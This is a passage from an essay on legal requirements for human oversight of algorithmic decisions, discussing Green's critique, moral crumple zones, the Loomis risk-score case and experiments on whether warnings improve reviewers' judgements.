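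The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that tell companies how to meet the Act's requirements. These were still being prepared when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote. They propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers would have to keep up with it. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement by experiment might be the best method, but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A checklist of known causes and remedies would be cheaper, but an office could complete it without finding out whether its reviewers catch errors.

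National authorities have begun to issue advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency has a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, based on the June 2024 text. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias, and that developing compliance tests will be complex.

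### Green's criticism

Green thinks rules like these are mistaken in principle. He examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world that deal with human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

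Green argues that all three approaches assign people a task they can't perform. Restricting solely automated decisions does little where an official already signs every decision, as is usual in courts and child protection. Discretion doesn't help much if people override the wrong outputs, as he thinks American judges often did when they rejected recommendations to release defendants. "Meaningful" oversight usually means the reviewer understands the system, but in several experiments explanations made people trust a system's output more even when it was wrong.

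Green takes up Bainbridge's objection to having people check a system that outperforms them, and adds that judging a prediction can be harder than making one. He also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing. The court upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score, but consulting a score is pointless if it may never change a sentence.

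Green concludes from this that oversight rules make matters worse, because they make flawed systems look respectable. An agency that would struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can say that a human makes the final decision. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits.

His claim about ability seems too sweeping, since he acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny hotline overrode many wrong scores. His claim about respectability holds up better because it can be true even if some reviewers succeed. It requires only that the rules let an agency assume, without checking, that its own reviewers do.

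### The moral crumple zone

A person whose approval is only a formality may still take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term in its title for cases in which people misattribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

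Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. The chief cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The officers deserved some blame, as Green concedes, because they could have investigated properly before arresting anyone. Elish's idea fits better where the reviewer had no chance to investigate, as when an Army board recommended reprimanding a Patriot officer for not aborting a missile within ten seconds. She developed the idea from high-profile accidents and their press coverage, so her work shows that people misplace blame this way, but not how often.

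The crumple zone can be compatible with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's suggestion that officials follow a system's recommendation to protect themselves, because that protection may not last. Ordinarily, nobody investigates an approval, while an override attracts attention at once. After a scandal, investigators look for the person who signed the form. A clerk who approves a proposal to stay out of trouble may therefore be safe for years and then be the only person anyone can blame. Laws that require a named human overseer make the person to blame easier to identify.

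### Putting the duty on the institution

Green doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised. His proposal would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, agencies would have to justify the algorithm and win public approval before adopting it. The human role would then depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far independent evidence shows that the algorithm is reliable.

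| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| Reliable algorithm | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

This is more honest than requiring a signature in every case. If housing benefit follows fixed rules and the program applies them reliably, the office could let the program decide and use its clerks for appeals and unusual cases. In Poland, where software graded something as vague as job readiness from unreliable data, using the table would have left the decision to counsellors alone.

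Green would require experiments before the launch of any system in which people work with an algorithm, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the professionals who will do the job. None of the policies he surveyed required this. The experiments should compare how well the system and people perform separately and together. If a program gets 5% of cases wrong both by itself and with a clerk reviewing it, the review delays decisions and gives people someone to blame without reducing the error rate.

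Reviewers who do well in the laboratory may not still be careful two years later, so Green also wants agencies to monitor them after the launch and record their overrides. He gives no scheme for sampling decisions, but an office could have experienced staff decide 400 randomly chosen approved files again every few months, without seeing the program's proposal. If they found eight clear errors, the true error rate among approved files would probably be between 1% and 4%, and later samples would help show whether it was getting worse. The duty would fall on managers, who, unlike the clerk, can hire more reviewers or withdraw the program.

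As an example of public approval, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's consent since 2018 to use surveillance technology. A council may approve a bad system, and an agency that tests its own project has reason to make the test easy. His scheme also covers only governments, so it would not have applied to an insurer like Cigna. Still, a published test gives critics something more definite to challenge than a statement that "a human makes the final decision."

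Green would still object to some systems even if their reviewers were perfect, because catching errors in a system with an unjust purpose only makes it work better and harder to oppose. This objection is to particular uses of algorithms, though, and reviewers were never likely to resolve it.

### Has a legal duty ever changed what reviewers do?

The most direct evidence concerns the Wisconsin court's remedy in *Loomis*, which lets judges see the risk score only with a list of warnings about the tool's limitations. This is close to the weakest reading of "remain aware". *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

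The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not whether they would grant bail. Participants became no better at picking out the defendants who did reoffend. Putting the warnings into plain language, or adding that the predictions were not very accurate, made essentially no difference. When the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and a reward for correct answers, people followed the advice less often, but mainly when it was closer to the truth.

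This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on awareness, because the participants took in the warning and still didn't make better decisions. But they were not judges, their decisions didn't affect any defendant's freedom, and they got only a warning. The experiment didn't test duties to provide more time, independent evidence or regular testing. Training about the errors themselves helped somewhat in Skitka's simulator, so better instruction may achieve more than a warning.

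Kentucky's bail rule seems to have changed what judges did, but much of the effect faded, and the rule required judges to consider the scores, not to check them. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often reviewers caught errors before and after Article 22 took effect in 2018. Such a comparison is still possible for Article 14 if offices start measuring before its duties apply in December 2027. They could plant errors in their reviewers' work now and again after that date to see whether the detection rate rises.
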